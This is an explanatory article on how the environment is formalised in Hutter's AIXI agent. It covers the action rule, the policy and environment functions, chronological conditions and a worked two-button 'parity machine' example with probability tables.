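# The environment in AIXI: a computable distribution over percepts that the agent does not know

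## The agent, the environment and the problem AIXI addresses

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent, one that learns from rewards how to collect more of them. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and developed it at length in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). The definition specifies what the agent would do in any situation, though no computer could carry it out exactly. The agent's environment is everything it interacts with. Mathematically, the environment is a probability distribution over possible responses to the agent's next action, given everything that has happened so far. Hutter assumes that some program could compute these probabilities, but the agent starts out knowing neither the program nor the probabilities.

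*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses a thought experiment to explain why it defines an agent that nobody can run. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial, since a program could search every line of play to the end. Driving a car or surviving in the wild would not be, because nobody has specified those problems exactly. AIXI is Hutter's attempt to specify the general problem, in which the designer does not know in advance what environment the agent will face or what will earn it rewards there.

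### The interaction cycle

The agent and the environment take turns. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$. The environment then returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. Then cycle $k+1$ begins.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO controlled by AIXI. Its actions are signals to a loudspeaker and to the motors in its limbs, and its observations are camera images and microphone signals. The reward might combine the robot's battery level and the condition of its body with marks from a human teacher. The robot would start with essentially no knowledge of the world, and Hutter expects that it would run out of battery without a teacher. Rewards can also be much less frequent. In chess, for example, the agent's actions are its moves, the opponent is part of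 the environment, and the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

Hutter's 2003 account models the cycle as two Turing machines, one for the agent and one for the environment. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a device that follows a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on tapes. The two machines share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape, which holds what Hutter calls its "secrets", so the agent sees the percepts but not the calculation that produced them. Because a symbol must be on the tape before a machine can read it, no percept can depend on an action that the agent has yet to take. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) also describes AIXI's environment as a machine with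 an input tape for actions and an output tape for percepts.

Without the reward, the agent and the environment are interchangeable, since each reads what the other writes. The reward breaks this symmetry, and Hutter gives a practical reason for wanting it broken. The agent's environment will eventually be made up of humans, who want to set the standard of right and wrong for the agent rather than have the agent set it for them.

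### Histories, rewards and probabilities

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of possible actions and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of possible percepts, both finite. After $t$ cycles the agent and the environment have produced a history, $a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t$. The set $\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E}$ contains all pairs of an action and a percept, and $(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*$ contains all finite sequences of such pairs, including the empty sequence, which is the history before the first cycle. With two actions and two percepts, there is one history of length zero, four of length one, and sixteen of length two.

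The symbol $\Delta$ before a set denotes the set of all probability distributions over it. If there are only two percepts, the probability of the first determines the whole distribution, so $\Delta\mathcal{E}$ amounts to the interval from 0 to 1. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions based on the history. An environment, $\nu$, gives the probabilities of the next percept based on the history and the latest action. The true environment, $\mu$, generates the agent's percepts. The letter $\mu$ is Hutter's, and the rest of this notation follows *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Hutter's early papers use $y$ for actions and $x$ for percepts, and the 2000 paper uses "credits" for rewards.

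The agent lives for $m$ cycles and tries to maximize $r_1+\cdots+r_m$. At cycle $k$ it can no longer change the earlier rewards, so only $r_k+\cdots+r_m$ matters. Hutter keeps $m$ finite mainly because the sum might have no limit if the agent lived forever. Kim and Lee let the agent live forever but multiply a reward $i$ steps away by $\gamma^i$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which keeps the sum finite. In both cases the agent has to look beyond the next reward. A chess player who maximized only the reward of the next move would play very badly, because almost every move earns nothing.

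An agent's lifetime can be finite but very long. Hutter considers a lifetime of about $2^{32}$ cycles, in which each action and percept together take up about $2^{16}$ bits, so there are about $2^{65536}$ possible action-percept pairs. The agent could never try everything once, let alone wait for situations to repeat.

When outcomes depend on chance, the agent can only maximize the expected value of the reward sum, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action that brings reward 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected reward of 0.3. Conditional probability describes how probabilities change as evidence comes in. The probability of B given A is the probability of both together divided by the probability of A. If a sequence of bits begins 01 with probability 0.2 and begins 011 with probability 0.15, then the probability of a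 1 after seeing 01 is 0.15/0.2, or 0.75.

### Two theories that Hutter joined

Hutter started from two existing theories. In his 2005 book, he describes one as suited to active agents in known environments and the other as suited to passive prediction in unknown environments.

Decision theory deals with active agents. If an agent knows $\mu$ and $\mu$ involves no chance, then with finitely many actions, percepts and cycles there are only finitely many ways to behave, and a computer could try them all in advance. Hutter acknowledges that this is unremarkable, since the assumption of complete knowledge "has trivialized everything". If $\mu$ does involve chance, an agent that knows $\mu$ works backwards from the last cycle of its life. For every history that could lead up to that cycle, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. It then moves back one cycle at a time until it reaches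 the present. At each step, it adds the value of the best continuation to each possible reward, averages over the percepts using the probabilities in $\mu$, and picks the action with the highest result. Hutter calls this agent AIμ, and no other policy has a higher expected reward in $\mu$.

Ray Solomonoff gave the theory for passive prediction in 1964. It uses a universal Turing machine $U$, which can simulate any other Turing machine when given a suitable program, a finite string of bits. The theory assigns each string $x$ the probability that $U$'s output begins with $x$ when its input comes from fair coin flips. A given program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so strings with short programs get a high probability. One 20-bit program counts as much as 1,024 programs of 30 bits, which expresses Occam's preference for simple explanations in numbers. The prediction for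 the next symbol is its conditional probability given the symbols so far. Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever some program can compute those probabilities, even if the predictor does not know which program. For example, after the first few binary digits of π, the predictor gives the correct next digit a high probability.

But Solomonoff's predictor does not affect what it predicts, just as a weather forecast does not change the weather. A move in chess does change what the opponent does next, and Hutter pointed out in the 2000 paper that game playing and other active tasks do not reduce to prediction. His main idea was to let Solomonoff's distribution take the agent's actions as an input, and then use it in place of $\mu$ in decision theory.

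### The action rule

In every cycle AIXI considers all programs that would have output exactly the percepts it has received, given the actions it has taken. A program of $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$. AIXI then takes the action with the highest weighted total reward over the rest of its life, on the understanding that it will choose in the same way after each further percept. Hutter gives the rule in one line:

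$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a_k$ | the action in the current cycle, $k$ |
| $\arg\max_{a_k}$ | the action for which the expression to its right is largest |
| $o_i r_i$ | the percept of cycle $i$, observation and reward |
| $m$ | the last cycle of the agent's life |
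| $U$ | the universal Turing machine |
| $q$ | a program for $U$, which serves as one candidate for the environment |
| $\ell(q)$ | the length of $q$ in bits |

The condition under the last sum admits a program $q$ only if $U$, running $q$ on the whole sequence of actions, outputs the whole sequence of percepts. Before cycle $k$, those actions and percepts are the ones that occurred, so a program that gets a single past percept wrong is permanently excluded. AIXI learns by eliminating programs in this way. From cycle $k$ onward, the actions and percepts are hypothetical, and the sums and maxima run through all of them. Every $q$ is deterministic, but the rule also covers noisy environments because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

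A made-up example shows why the maxima and sums alternate. Suppose a robot lives for two cycles. In each cycle it turns left or right and receives a reward of 0 or 1, with no observation. Suppose also that only three programs exist. The first is 3 bits long and outputs a reward of 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn. The other two, of 4 and 5 bits, do the reverse. The programs have weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, so the total weight is 4/32 for rewarding left turns and 3/32 for rewarding right turns.

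If the robot turns left first and gets a 1, only the 3-bit program remains possible. A second left turn then brings the total reward to 2, which contributes 8/32 at the program's weight of 4/32. If the robot gets a 0, the 3-bit program is ruled out, and the robot switches to the right and ends with a total of 1, which contributes 3/32. Turning left first is therefore worth 11/32. The same calculation for turning right first gives 6/32 plus 4/32, or 10/32, so AIXI turns left. (Dividing by the three programs' total weight, 7/32, gives an expected reward of 11/7 for turning left first, but dividing both options by the same number does not change the choice.) If the robot had to fix both turns beforehand, its best plan would be to turn left twice, which is worth only 8/32. The 3/32 difference is the value of reacting to the first percept, and the formula includes it because the maximum over the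 second action comes after the sum over the first percept.

The true environment $\mu$ does not appear in AIXI's rule. To apply the rule, the agent needs its own history, the machine $U$, the lifetime $m$ and the lengths of programs. The environment influences AIXI's choice only through the percepts already in the history. AIμ follows the same rule, but with the probability of the percepts under $\mu$ in place of AIXI's sum over programs.

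Hutter called the resulting theory "parameterless", though someone still has to choose $m$ and $U$. A program that is short on one universal machine may be longer on another. The difference is at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two machines. It can matter over a finite life, though theorists often treat it as negligible.

### How researchers describe and use AIXI now

AIXI serves as a reference point, not a design to build. Hutter calls it a formal definition more than an algorithm, and Google DeepMind's *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents it as the "theoretical gold standard" for intelligent behavior. The versions people have built are simplified approximations. By 2012 one of these, MC-AIXI-CTW, had learned to play TicTacToe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

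*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses how AI might develop from roughly human-level systems to ones that outperform large organizations of human experts. It treats AIXI as the upper limit that such systems can approach but never reach. It uses Hutter's description of the problem (he is a co-author), in which the agent faces an unknown environment, considers all computable environments as hypotheses, and updates their probabilities as observations arrive. The paper measures agents by the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest score almost by construction, since it maximizes expected reward under the same kind of weighting. Genewein and colleagues accept that another agent may well do better in any single environment, and that it has been hard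 to derive practical, scalable algorithms from the theory. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for a combustion engine.

Researchers also still use AIXI as a starting point for new theory. AIXI uses explicit hypotheses about its environment, as did every other agent with comparable optimality results until Kim and Lee presented AIQI, which uses none. AIQI predicts its own future rewards directly from the history and a proposed action. Kim and Lee proved that, under certain conditions, its behavior comes arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run.

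## Policy and environment as functions of the history

AIXI's action rule runs through programs, but the problem it addresses needs only two functions, one for the agent and one for the environment. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines them like this:

$$\pi:(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*\to\Delta\mathcal{A}\qquad\qquad\nu:(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*\times\mathcal{A}\to\Delta\mathcal{E}$$

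Each function's possible inputs are to the left of the arrow and its possible outputs are to the right. The policy's input is a history, the environment's input is a history and an action, and both functions return a probability distribution. The probability that the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ is $\pi(a\mid h)$. If the agent takes $a$ after $h$, the probability of percept $e$ is $\nu(e\mid h,a)$.

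Leike usually treats the agent and its policy as the same thing, because the policy determines what the agent does in every possible situation. He justifies dividing a robot's life into cycles by pointing out that its electronics run at discrete frequencies, even though the physical world changes continuously. The sets $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{E}$ are finite because the robot takes in and sends out only a finite amount of information per cycle.

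The environment has one more argument than the policy because the agent acts first in each cycle. When the agent chooses $a_k$, the history consists of $k-1$ complete pairs. The percept $e_k$ comes after $a_k$ and may depend on it. Without the extra argument, an action could affect percepts only from the next cycle onward. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) avoids the extra argument by allowing a history to end in an action. Its set of histories is $(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*\cup(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*\times\mathcal{A}$, in the notation used above. The policy applies to histories that are empty or end in a percept, and the environment's predictions apply to histories that end in an action.

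### The parity machine

Suppose a machine has two buttons, $\mathtt{a}$ and $\mathtt{b}$, and gives a reward of 0 or 1 after every press. The agent observes nothing else, so the percept is just the reward. Pressing $\mathtt{a}$ always gives 0. Pressing $\mathtt{b}$ gives 1 with probability 0.9 if the agent has pressed $\mathtt{a}$ an odd number of times so far, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. We call this the "parity machine" because the reward for $\mathtt{b}$ depends on the parity of the number of $\mathtt{a}$ presses, meaning whether it is odd or even.

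Here $\mathcal{A}=\{\mathtt{a},\mathtt{b}\}$ and $\mathcal{E}=\{0,1\}$. If $N(h)$ is the number of times that $\mathtt{a}$ occurs in the history $h$, the machine is the function

$$\mu(1\mid h,\mathtt{a})=0,\qquad \mu(1\mid h,\mathtt{b})=\begin{cases}0.9 & \text{if } N(h)\text{ is odd}\\ 0.1 & \text{if } N(h)\text{ is even}\end{cases}$$

and the probability of a 0 is whatever remains. For the first three cycles, $\mu$ needs a value for histories of length zero, one and two. There are $1+4+16=21$ of these, and the agent can follow each with either button, so a complete table would have 42 entries. Half of them, the ones for button $\mathtt{a}$, are 0. Of the other 21, ten are 0.9 and eleven are 0.1. These are a few of the rows:

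| History $h$ | $N(h)$ | Probability of a 1 after pressing $\mathtt{a}$ | Probability of a 1 after pressing $\mathtt{b}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $\mathtt{a}0$ | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| $\mathtt{a}1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| $\mathtt{b}1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $\mathtt{a}0\,\mathtt{a}0$ | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $\mathtt{b}1\,\mathtt{a}0$ | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

An agent that knew all this and had only one cycle left would press $\mathtt{b}$ for the 0.1 chance of a reward. With two or more cycles left, it would do better to press $\mathtt{a}$ once, giving up that chance in the first cycle, and press $\mathtt{b}$ from then on.

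### Histories that never occur

The table has a row for the history $\mathtt{a}1$, which cannot happen because button $\mathtt{a}$ never produces a 1. Eight of the 21 histories contain a 1 immediately after an $\mathtt{a}$, and $\mu$ still has values for all of them.

The function is defined even on histories that nothing could produce, because its domain $(\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*$ contains every finite sequence of action-percept pairs. Restricting the domain to possible histories would be awkward, since each environment would then have its own domain. With a common domain, we can compare the predictions of any two environments on the same history.

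A history can also be impossible because of the policy. An agent that always presses $\mathtt{b}$ will never face the history $\mathtt{a}0$, but its policy must still include a distribution over actions for that case. These values are useful for working out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Conditional probability is normally defined as a ratio, which has no value when the condition has probability zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the probability of a continuation directly, as the product of the values of $\pi$ and $\nu$ in the cycles still to come. This definition agrees with the ratio wherever the ratio exists, and it also covers what the paper calls counterfactual events. For example, if the agent that always presses $\mathtt{b}$ were given the history $\mathtt{a}0$, its expected next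 reward would be 0.9.

Veness and colleagues define the next percept's probability as a ratio of the probabilities of whole percept sequences, so their definition gives no value after $\mathtt{a}1$. No agent could notice if the value there changed from 0.9 to 0.3, because no agent can reach that history.

### Functions without chance

A policy is deterministic if it always gives probability 1 to a single action, and an environment is deterministic if it always gives probability 1 to a single percept. For a deterministic policy, Leike writes $a=\pi(h)$, as if the function returned the action itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a deterministic environment that they call the simplest possible. The agent outputs 0 or 1, there is no observation, and the reward equals the action. The parity machine isn't deterministic,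 but it would be if its probabilities were 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.1.

Deterministic policies are a special case, but an agent that knows its environment needs no others to act optimally. Leike cites a theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy, as long as the action and percept sets are finite, the rewards are bounded and the discounts have a finite sum. The intuition is that choosing at random between two actions earns an average of what each would earn, which can't be more than the better action would earn.

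Hutter's early papers describe both sides with deterministic functions. In Hutter's 2000 paper they have the types

$$p:X^*\to Y^*\qquad\qquad q:Y^*\to X^*$$

where $X$ is the set of percepts and $Y$ the set of actions. The policy $p$ takes the percepts so far and returns all the actions up to the current cycle, so $y_{1:k}=p(x_{<k})$. The notation $y_{1:k}$ stands for $y_1\ldots y_k$, and $x_{<k}$ stands for $x_1\ldots x_{k-1}$. The environment $q$ takes all the actions so far and returns all the percepts, so $x_{1:k}=q(y_{1:k})$.

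| Hutter's early notation | Later notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $y_k$ | $a_k$ | action in cycle $k$ |
| $x_k$ | $e_k$ | percept in cycle $k$ |
| $p$ | deterministic $\pi$ | policy |
| $q$ | deterministic $\nu$ | environment |
| $\mu(q)$, a distribution over functions $q$ | $\mu$, a function that returns distributions | environment that involves chance |

Because $q$ takes a whole sequence of actions, the older types allow its early percepts to depend on later actions. For example, if actions and percepts are both 0 or 1, a function $q$ that returns the actions in reverse order has the right type, but its first percept is the agent's last action, which the agent has not yet taken. Hutter excludes such functions by requiring $p$ and $q$ to run on chronological Turing machines, two machines that share an action tape and a percept tape and have private work tapes.

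The machines are called "chronological" because neither can read a symbol on the shared tapes before the other has written it. Each action and each percept is a binary word, and no word is the beginning of another, so the reading machine can tell where each one ends. Each machine's work tape starts empty, and the machine can use it to store anything it has read or written.

Every such machine computes a chronological function, and Hutter (2003) notes that for every computable chronological function there is a chronological machine that computes it. A pair of machines $(p,q)$ produces exactly one sequence of actions and percepts. Under the later type, $\nu$ takes only the history and the current action as inputs, so it cannot depend on future actions and needs no separate rule about timing.

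### How the agent's own actions drop out

Hutter's $p$ takes only percepts, while $\pi$ takes the agent's past actions as well. If the policy is deterministic, this makes no difference to what the agent does, because its past actions follow from its policy and the percepts. The first action is $a_1=\pi(\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the empty history. The second is

$$a_2=\pi(a_1e_1)=\pi\big(\pi(\epsilon)\,e_1\big)$$

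which depends only on $e_1$. In the third cycle, $a_3=\pi(a_1e_1a_2e_2)$. Substituting the expressions for $a_1$ and $a_2$ leaves only $e_1$ and $e_2$. Hutter calls this recursive substitution, and it works for any number of cycles. Kim and Lee write $\pi'(e_{<t})$ for the sequence of actions that a deterministic policy takes when the percepts are $e_{<t}$.

For example, suppose that an agent starts with button $\mathtt{a}$, presses the same button again after a reward of 1, and switches after a reward of 0. This rule refers to the agent's previous action. Because the agent switches once for each 0, the same rule can be written using only rewards, as "press $\mathtt{a}$ if the number of 0s so far is even, and $\mathtt{b}$ if it is odd". Similarly, past percepts in a deterministic environment can be computed from the agent's actions, so the environment can be written as a function of the actions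 alone, which is Hutter's $q$.

The substitution doesn't work if the policy involves chance. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose its first button and then presses that button forever. Its second action depends on which button it pressed first. A function of the rewards alone would return the same distribution for either button, so it can't describe this agent. In general, $\pi$ therefore has to take past actions as input too.

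Hutter's early notation handles chance differently, by putting a probability distribution, $\mu(q)$, over deterministic environments. For the parity machine, suppose we draw a bit for each cycle before the first cycle, with probability 0.1 of a 1 and 0.9 of a 0. Whenever the agent presses $\mathtt{b}$, the machine works out the reward that is more likely given the parity, and gives the opposite reward if the bit for that cycle is 1. After the draw, the machine is deterministic. For three cycles there are eight possible strings of bits, and so eight deterministic environments. The one without any 1s has probability $0.9^3=0.729$. The probability that the parity machine responds to some actions with some percepts is the total probability of the deterministic environments that would do so. The mathematics is the same under both of Hutter's interpretations of the distribution: the environment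 may really be random, or it may be deterministic and we may just not know which one it is.

In 2000 he also proved that AIμ takes the same actions under both descriptions. He wrote out the proof for an agent choosing its second action with three cycles to live, and left the general case because the argument is the same and the notation becomes messy. The crucial step is the equation

$$\max_{y_3(\cdot)}\sum_{x_2}\ldots=\sum_{x_2}\max_{y_3}\ldots$$

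in which the dots stand for the same expression on both sides. On the left, the agent chooses a function $y_3(\cdot)$ in advance, with one reply for each percept $x_2$ that it might receive. On the right, it waits for $x_2$ and then picks the best reply. The two sides are equal because the choice of a reply to one percept does not restrict the reply to another. A policy is a complete plan of this kind, so an agent loses nothing by fixing its whole policy before the first cycle.

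### Counting policies and environments

With two actions, two percepts and three cycles, a full deterministic policy assigns one of the two actions to each of the 21 histories of length zero, one or two, so there are $2^{21}$ such policies. A full deterministic environment assigns one of the two percepts to each of the 42 pairs of a history and an action, so there are $2^{42}$ such environments.

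After recursive substitution, a policy only has to specify an action for each of the $1+2+4=7$ percept sequences of length zero, one or two. An environment has to specify a percept for each of the $2+4+8=14$ action sequences of length one, two or three.

| | Inputs of the full function | Full functions | Inputs after substitution | Functions after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 21 | $2^{21}=2{,}097{,}152$ | 7 | $2^7=128$ |
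| Environment | 42 | $2^{42}\approx 4.4$ trillion | 14 | $2^{14}=16{,}384$ |

The gap comes entirely from inputs that can't occur. A deterministic policy can reach only 7 of the 21 histories, because half of the histories of length one and three quarters of those of length two contain an action it would not have taken. Its values for the other 14 don't affect its behavior, so $2^{14}$ full policies share each behavior. For environments, 28 of the 42 values have no effect, so about 268 million full functions share each behavior.

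Hutter's requirement that functions be chronological also removes many candidates. Of the $2^{24}$ functions from sequences of three actions to sequences of three percepts, only $2^{14}$, or one in 1,024, are chronological.

The 128 deterministic policies and 16,384 deterministic environments form about two million pairs, but these pairs produce only 64 different histories of length three. Each percept the agent receives reveals one of the environment's 14 values and rules out half of the remaining deterministic environments, leaving 2,048 after three cycles. If policies and environments can be stochastic, there are infinitely many of each, because each value can be any probability between 0 and 1.

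### What policies and environments have in common

The two functions are so similar that Wyeth and Hutter use the same kind of mathematical object for both. Meulemans and colleagues do too, and call the two versions "policy-like" and "environment-like". Apart from the names of the sets, their types differ only in that the environment's input ends in an action, because the agent moves first.

The reward breaks this symmetry because percepts contain one and actions don't, though Hutter claims only that it removes the symmetry "somewhat". The types of $\pi$ and $\nu$ don't show the difference, since the reward is part of each percept in $\mathcal{E}$ and matters only when comparing policies to find the best one. An environment may learn from the agent, and may even treat part of each action as a reward. But the definition doesn't require an environment to learn, whereas the agent has a quantity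 to maximize. The agent can also become more intelligent than its environment.

The similarity between the two types is useful when there are several agents. Meulemans and colleagues describe a shared environment that takes all the agents' histories and current actions and returns a distribution over all their percepts. The agents act at the same time, without seeing each other's current actions. Combining the shared environment with the other agents' policies, and averaging over the percepts and actions that one agent doesn't see, gives the environment that agent faces. This personal environment, as Meulemans and colleagues call it, has the same type as $\nu$ and includes the other agents' policies, along with any learning they do.

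The agent's policy is separate from the environment. Leike calls this the dualistic model and considers it accurate for a chess program, but often not for real-world agents, which are part of their environment.

### The history distribution

A policy and an environment together determine how likely each history is. The probability of the history before cycle $t$, written $h_{<t}$, is

$$\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)$$

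The product has one factor for the action and one for the percept in each cycle. It ends at $t-1$ because $h_{<t}$ contains $t-1$ pairs. Leike's thesis prints $t$ as the upper limit, which is one cycle too many. The limits match in the versions by Kim and Lee and by Meulemans and colleagues.

As an example, suppose that an agent at the parity machine presses $\mathtt{a}$ in the first cycle. In every later cycle it presses $\mathtt{b}$ with probability 0.8 and $\mathtt{a}$ with probability 0.2. One possible run looks like this:

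| Cycle | History before it | Action | Its probability under $\pi$ | Reward | Its probability under $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | $\mathtt{a}$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | $\mathtt{a}0$ | $\mathtt{b}$ | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | $\mathtt{a}0\,\mathtt{b}1$ | $\mathtt{b}$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |

In cycle 2 the agent has pressed $\mathtt{a}$ once, so $\mathtt{b}$ is likely to yield a reward of 1. The same is true in cycle 3, but this time $\mathtt{b}$ yields no reward. If the agent had pressed $\mathtt{a}$ again in cycle 2, the count would have been even in cycle 3, and $\mathtt{b}$ would have yielded a reward of 1 with a probability of only 0.1.

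The actions contribute $1\times0.8\times0.8=0.64$ and the rewards contribute $1\times0.9\times0.1=0.09$, so the probability of this history is $0.64\times0.09=0.0576$. Kim and Lee also separate the formula into a product of policy factors and a product of environment factors. Describing the machine in terms of bits gives the same 0.09. Since $\mathtt{a}$ always gives reward 0, the first bit can be 0 or 1, but the second must be 0 and the third must be 1. The strings 001 and 101 have probabilities 0.081 and 0.009, which add up to 0.09.

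The probabilities of all 64 histories of length three add up to 1. Given everything before the last reward, the probabilities of its possible values add up to 1, so summing over them removes the last environment factor. Summing over the last action then removes the last policy factor. Repeating these two steps for the second and first cycles removes the remaining factors and leaves 1.

If the agent instead presses $\mathtt{a}$ once and then always $\mathtt{b}$, every policy factor is 0 or 1, and only four histories have a positive probability:

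| History | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathtt{a}0\,\mathtt{b}1\,\mathtt{b}1$ | 0.81 | 2 |
| $\mathtt{a}0\,\mathtt{b}1\,\mathtt{b}0$ | 0.09 | 1 |
| $\mathtt{a}0\,\mathtt{b}0\,\mathtt{b}1$ | 0.09 | 1 |
| $\mathtt{a}0\,\mathtt{b}0\,\mathtt{b}0$ | 0.01 | 0 |

Weighting the total rewards by their probabilities gives an expected total of 1.8, the best that any policy can achieve here in three cycles. The expected total is about 1.31 for the agent that presses $\mathtt{a}$ one fifth of the time after the first cycle, and only 0.3 for an agent that always presses $\mathtt{b}$. All three agents face the same function $\mu$. It doesn't specify which buttons an agent will press, so the probability of a history can't be calculated from $\mu$ alone.

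## Why the environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts

A joint distribution over two things, such as height and weight, gives a probability to every combination of them, and these probabilities add up to 1. The environment does not do this for actions and percepts. It gives probabilities to percepts only, after someone has supplied the actions. Leike writes the probability of the percepts $e_{1:t}$ for the supplied actions $a_{1:t}$ as $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$. An environment in this form is a contextual measure, with the actions as the context. (Leike lets the probabilities add up to less than 1, because a program can stop producing percepts.)

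### The chronological condition

Leike's definition begins with infinite sequences. A contextual measure takes an infinite sequence of actions, $a_{1:\infty}$, and returns a distribution over sequences of percepts. As with Hutter's early functions, this alone would let an early percept depend on a late action. The chronological condition rules that out:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:\infty})=\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:\infty})\quad\text{whenever}\quad a_{1:t}=a'_{1:t}$$

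If two action sequences agree for the first $t$ cycles, the first $t$ percepts must have the same probabilities under both, so Leike drops the later actions and writes $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$.

Hutter's equivalent condition for finite sequences is that the probability of a percept sequence, summed over the last percept, must not depend on the last action. At the parity machine, the rewards 1, 1 have probability 0.01 if the agent presses $\mathtt{b}$ twice. If it then presses $\mathtt{a}$, the two extended sequences have probabilities 0.01 and 0. If it presses $\mathtt{b}$ instead, they have probabilities 0.009 and 0.001. The sum is 0.01 in both cases, as the condition requires.

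Two identities translate between the contextual measure and the one-step function from the previous section:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)\qquad\qquad\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)=\frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

The first identity multiplies the one-step probabilities along the history. The second recovers the last one-step probability by division, which works only if the earlier percepts have positive probability.

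### Eight distributions in one table

For the parity machine, the first identity gives

$$\mu(0,1,1\,\|\,\mathtt{a},\mathtt{b},\mathtt{b})=1\times0.9\times0.9=0.81\qquad\qquad\mu(1,1,1\,\|\,\mathtt{b},\mathtt{b},\mathtt{b})=0.1^3=0.001$$

There are eight strings of three buttons and eight strings of three rewards, so $\mu$ has 64 values for three cycles:

| Buttons | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | Total |
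|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathtt{aaa}$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\mathtt{aab}$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\mathtt{aba}$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\mathtt{abb}$ | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\mathtt{baa}$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\mathtt{bab}$ | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
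| $\mathtt{bba}$ | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| $\mathtt{bbb}$ | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 1 |

Each of the eight rows is a probability distribution, so the table adds up to 8, whereas a joint distribution would add up to 1. The first column alone adds up to 4.539, which can't be the probability of three zeros because it is greater than 1.

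The excess comes from the actions. The empty history has the value 1. Adding either button leaves the value at 1, because no percept has occurred yet, so the two continuations have a total value of 2. Each further action doubles the total again, to 4 and then 8, while adding a percept only divides up the value already there. Wyeth and Hutter observe the same thing about the mixture of environments that AIXI uses in place of $\mu$.

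Dividing every entry by 8 would produce a joint distribution, but it would also introduce a policy, namely an agent that tosses a fair coin for each button. Wyeth and Hutter use this construction to turn an environment into an ordinary distribution over histories, and they note that any other probabilities for the actions would do as well. For the coin-tossing agent, the history $\mathtt{a}0\,\mathtt{b}1\,\mathtt{b}1$ has probability $0.81/8$, or about 0.101. For the agent in the previous section that presses $\mathtt{a}$ first and then $\mathtt{b}$ four fifths of the time, it has probability $0.64\times0.81=0.5184$. For an agent that always presses $\mathtt{b}$, it has probability 0. The machine contributes the factor 0.81 in all three cases, and the agent contributes the rest. In general,

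$$\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})\,\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})$$

so a joint distribution over actions and percepts exists only once the policy is fixed.

### Leike's objection to the word "conditional"

Hutter's 2005 book calls these environments "chronological conditional semimeasures". Leike finds the name confusing because the environments do not specify conditional probabilities. Computing the conditional probability of percepts given actions requires dividing by the probability of the actions, and the environment does not assign probabilities to actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, kept the old name but added a warning to this effect. A year later Leike's thesis replaced "conditional" with "contextual", but Meulemans and colleagues still use "conditional".

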